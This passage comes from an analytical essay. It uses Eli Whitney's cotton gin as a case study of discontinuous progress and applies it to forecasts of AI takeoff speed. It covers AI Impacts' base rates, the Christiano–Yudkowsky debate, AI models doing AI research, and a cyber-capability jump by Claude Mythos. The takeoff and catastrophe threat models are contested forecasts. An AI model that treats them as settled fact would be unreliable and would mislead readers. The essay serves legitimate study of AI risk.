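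Later scholars have accepted different parts of the argument. Olmstead and Rhode think Lakwete made a strong case that the bottleneck was less severe than people had assumed, but they credit Whitney with a gin that could remove fuzzy seeds economically. Ron, writing in 2025, goes further and denies that the gin was essential to the rise of cotton in the Deep South. But he accepts that it greatly increased output per worker, and says that even a tenth of the fiftyfold improvement Whitney claimed would have been significant. Bisno, in a 2026 poster, assumes the gin had a role in starting the cotton boom and focuses on what came afterwards, including a "radical break" in the 1850s, when huge steam-driven gins and presses became normal. None of these scholars estimates how much Whitney's gin reduced the cost of cotton.

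### Better seed

Some of the growth that popular accounts credit to the gin came from better cotton plants. Olmstead and Rhode collected 704,800 daily observations of the work of 6,200 enslaved people on 142 plantations. Between 1801 and 1862, the average amount of cotton each person picked in a day quadrupled, a rise of 2.3% a year. Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of this to new varieties, many of them descended from seed that Walter Burling obtained in Mexico City in 1806. The new plants had larger bolls that were easier to pick, and about a third of the picked cotton was lint, up from a quarter at most. One Mississippi planter thought the improved seed was almost as important as the gin.

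A rough calculation supports him. Olmstead and Rhode cite an earlier estimate, by Stanley Lebergott, that a worker picked 50 pounds of cotton a day in 1800 and 200 pounds in the 1850s. Allowing for the change in the share of lint in picked cotton, picking enough for 100 pounds of fibre took eight days in 1800 and one and a half in the 1850s. That saving of six and a half days is larger than the four days, at most, that a planter saved by replacing a foot gin, but tiny compared with the saving from replacing bare fingers. The plantation records begin in 1801, so they cannot show what drove growth in the 1790s, but they make the gin a poor explanation for the whole rise of cotton before the Civil War.

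AI Impacts tentatively doubts that Whitney's gin was a large discontinuity in cost per value, meaning a jump equal to at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, but thinks it may have been a moderate one. This is reasonable if foot gins could clean anything close to 25 pounds of short-staple cotton a day. If the seeds had to be picked out by hand, the jump was almost certainly large.

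## What does the case say about sudden progress in AI?

AI Impacts uses past technologies as a reference class, a set of past cases for estimating how likely something is in a new one. It reasons that if large jumps are rare across technologies, a large jump in AI is unlikely too, unless something about AI makes it an exception.

AI Impacts makes this argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI). The paper starts from a very low chance of a jump, then reviews eleven reasons why AI might be different. AI Impacts finds none of them convincing but considers the question open.

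Whether AI is likely to advance suddenly affects how people should forecast it. Katja Grace's *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015), written as AI Impacts began collecting cases, points out that extrapolating from past progress, or watching how fast machines replace workers, is useful if AI advances gradually but much less useful if it advances abruptly.

### Jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends in areas such as ship size, bridge spans and explosives. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, each produced a jump of over a century that was also robust, meaning it clearly broke from an established trend. Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one of these large, robust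 jumps.

The same data give very different rates of sudden advances depending on what one counts, so the 32% figure is not the chance that AI will have one in the next few years.

| Measure of large, robust jumps | Average result |
|---|---|
| Share of trends with at least one | 32% |
| Share of new data points that were one | 1.4% |
| Number per trend per year | 0.001 |
| Share of a trend's total progress that came from them | 14% |

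At an average rate of 0.001 a year, a given trend has about a 1% chance of such a jump over a decade. But that average includes long periods when technology changed much more slowly than it does now.

AI Impacts also chose trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, and it asked the public for examples and offered a bounty for them. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar technologies. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because AI Impacts examined some trends over only a short period and could have missed jumps outside it.

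The investigation also made jumps look less rare than AI Impacts had thought. When AI Impacts called the base rate extremely low, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. By 2020 it had found 63 events that caused such a jump, although only 15 of these were robust. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common.

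### Where the gin fits

Whitney's gin is one entry in this dataset, a moderate jump that was not robust, and people seldom argue over it on its own. Removing it would leave the ten large, robust events and the 32% unchanged. Grace mentions it as a famous invention that was not a clear jump. Penicillin is another, since AI Impacts found no jump in American syphilis deaths when the drug arrived. Fame is a poor guide to which inventions were jumps, but it is of some use, because nuclear weapons were both famous and a huge jump.

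The gin is more informative about the narrower question of how often products improve suddenly at their main job. AI Impacts distinguishes this kind of performance from a product's features, such as the size of a ship. The 16 product features it studied averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six measures of product performance had only two jumps in total, each equal to less than a century of progress at the previous rate. One of those two was Whitney's gin.

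AI Impacts suggests that measures of value might improve even more smoothly because developers who can see a large gain ahead will spend more to reach it, and the extra cost uses up much of the gain. Nuclear weapons fit this explanation because they were thousands of years ahead of trend in energy per pound, but not clearly a cheaper way to cause explosions. If AI follows the same pattern, a leap on one technical test would be less surprising than a leap in overall usefulness.

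The gin also bears on the idea that intelligence might depend on one simple insight that somebody could find all at once. AI Impacts would find that idea more persuasive if very simple inventions tended to cause jumps. Whitney's gin was simple enough to copy from a sketch, and its estimated lead in output per worker was at most 25 years. That counts slightly against the idea, but the gin is a single case with poor data.

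### The dispute over base rates

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length how much such history can show. Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on Astral Codex Ten.

Christiano expects fairly gradual progress. His test is whether the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling now takes about 25 years. He reasons that anyone who can build something impressive could have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, which would already have had an effect. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

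Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump in AI progress. He thinks truly transformative AI will come from a missing insight, not from making current systems bigger. He argues that the Wright brothers didn't enlarge a plane that could almost fly, and that no slightly weaker atomic bomb came before the first one.

Both Yudkowsky and Christiano can find support in AI Impacts' data. Astral Codex Ten refers to Grace's collection for examples of smooth progress, but the collection's ten large, robust events include nuclear weapons, one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples. Ships are one of Christiano's examples of gradual progress, yet AI Impacts puts the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, about 400 years ahead of trend, assuming linear or exponential growth. On a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, the lead is only 11 or 13 years. Alexander calls trading analogies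 like this "reference class tennis". The cotton gin isn't among the examples he lists for either side.

Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, tried to avoid hand-picked cases. He took 50 technologies that he considered a random enough sample and judged whether each had a plausible jump somewhere in its history. He judged that 12 (24%) had a big jump, counting the transistor, which he marked only as a maybe. The cotton gin wasn't in the sample. He made these judgements quickly and didn't measure trends, so his "big" doesn't correspond to AI Impacts' hundred years.

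Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought 24% was a reasonable chance for a big jump at some point in a technology's history. But the dispute about AI is over a jump around human-level ability, and a jump at one particular point is much less likely. Shah also argued that heavy investment makes jumps rarer, because people have already found the easy improvements, and that nobody could point to anything in AI that should cause one. For these reasons, he put the chance of such a jump in AI well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility that his whole way of thinking was wrong.

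Shah's point about investment is a reason not to infer much about AI from the gin. Few inventors are known to have been working on gins in 1793, and Whitney, a newcomer to cotton, had a working design within months. AI companies employ large teams to look for improvements, so a newcomer is less likely to find an easy one that everybody else missed.

Rob Bensinger, arguing for a view closer to Yudkowsky's, objected to using base rates here at all. Someone in 1800 told that new physics would one day make city-destroying bombs possible could not have estimated their power from the history of boats and buildings. Shah agreed that reference classes are less useful when a technology depends on something that new, but he doubted that human-level AI does, and this is the main point of disagreement. Past trends are a good guide if human-level AI is mostly a larger version of current AI, but a poor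 one if it needs a new principle.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one forecast to bet on, which was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score in 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one. However, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, so the result is weak evidence of a jump.

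### A gin cannot design a better gin

People did all the work of improving Whitney's gin. AI can do some of the research that leads to better AI, so each improvement could speed up the next.

AI Impacts replied to this objection that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough for long enough to dominate the world. It would take the objection more seriously if there were a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if quantitative models predicted very fast growth. It also noted that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last.

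That reply is weaker now that AI does a large share of AI research. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised, and it did none of the work fully autonomously.

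Claude's judgement about research has improved too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, when somebody had to choose what to do next. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The effect on speed is smaller so far. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report found that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is expected while people still lead most of the work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. The loop exists and is getting stronger, but these figures don't show whether it will last.

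Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about this too. Christiano argued that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it became great at it, so the effect would build up gradually. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might last a month, or even an hour. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones and grows without limit if each produces 1.001. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten suggested that Codex, an early coding model, already made AI research a little easier. If that counts, the mediocre stage has lasted more than four years, which supports Christiano's view. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that the rest of the stage could go much faster.

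### Jumps and faster growth

A jump may matter most as a sign of faster progress to come. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Some overlap is unsurprising, because when progress speeds up sharply, the first new record may already be far above the old trend.

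AI Impacts has no credible record between the improved copy of 1795 and modern gins, so nobody can tell from its figures whether gins improved faster after Whitney than before him.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are a clearer example of sudden progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared them with earlier models on four measures. On three, reasoning models brought a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training. The fourth, a set of coding problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

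### Seven months ahead of trend

AI Impacts applied its ten-year threshold to two AI trends and found no jump that met it in either. AlexNet, a neural network known for its success at labelling images in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend based on only two years of competition results. Chess programs improved so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that, as Grace remarks, a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out.

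More recent AI models have been judged against much faster trends. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. The paper found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

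Seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but ten years of progress is a much larger improvement in AI than it was in cotton ginning. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a UK government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, compared with every eight months before. Ten years would be 30 doublings at the faster rate, a billionfold improvement, and 15 at the slower one, an improvement of about 33,000 times. The improved copy of Whitney's gin was 23 years ahead of the earlier trend in 1795, when it ginned only about 2.1 times what that trend predicted.

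The two jumps look similar when compared as ratios instead of years. A seven-month lead means 3.4 times the expected capability if capabilities double every four months, and 1.8 times if they double every eight. At the growth rate of gins before Whitney, those ratios would equal leads of 37 and 18 years. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's index and the government's estimate may not measure the same thing, but it suggests that a jump as large as the gin's can happen in AI without coming near the ten-year threshold.

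The threshold also affects what AI Impacts would accept as evidence. It wrote that it would consider further jumps more likely if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure people had already been trying to improve. If "substantial" means ten years of progress at the previous rate, almost no advance could qualify in a field where measures double every few months. A threshold based on how far a new model exceeds its expected performance would suit AI better.

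Measuring a jump in years is still useful because it shows how much warning people lose. If a government takes three years to pass a law, the technology already advances by three years of ordinary progress in that time, and a seven-month jump adds little to that.

The size of the jump also depends on what Mythos is compared with, as it does for Whitney's gin and Eve's. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi reports an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the whole field, because Claude had previously been well behind OpenAI's models. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, disputes whether that analysis is meaningful.

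Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos was a big advance in finding flaws than in exploiting them. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Cotton production is hard to interpret for the same reason, because output can rise sharply when people put more into producing cotton, even without a much better machine.

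### Smooth progress can still be dangerous

Steady progress can have sudden effects. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its growth from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but its growth from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though its IQ triples in both years. Christiano replied that he also expected gradual progress on measures that matter, such as the number of jobs AI does or the money it earns, and challenged Yudkowsky to name a better measure.

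The evidence on jobs is mixed. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* reports that MIT researchers studied thousands of work tasks and found AI's abilities rising steadily rather than in surges. However, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) mentions contrary evidence from METR, a group that tests AI models. METR's evidence suggests that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. People whose jobs consist of such tasks could face rapid change even if AI's average progress is steady.

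In Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, takeoff could last less than a year even without a discontinuity. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives his central prediction as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Scott Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slopes are continuous but still deadly.

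A gradual takeoff would give people more chances to test weaker systems and pass laws, but it would also make planning harder. Raemon, a commenter quoted on Astral Codex Ten, worries that partial advances could keep changing the situation before anyone could carry out a plan, and that fairly unsophisticated systems might cause a catastrophe first. The cotton boom and the growth of slavery that came with it show how much harm can occur without a visible break in the trend.
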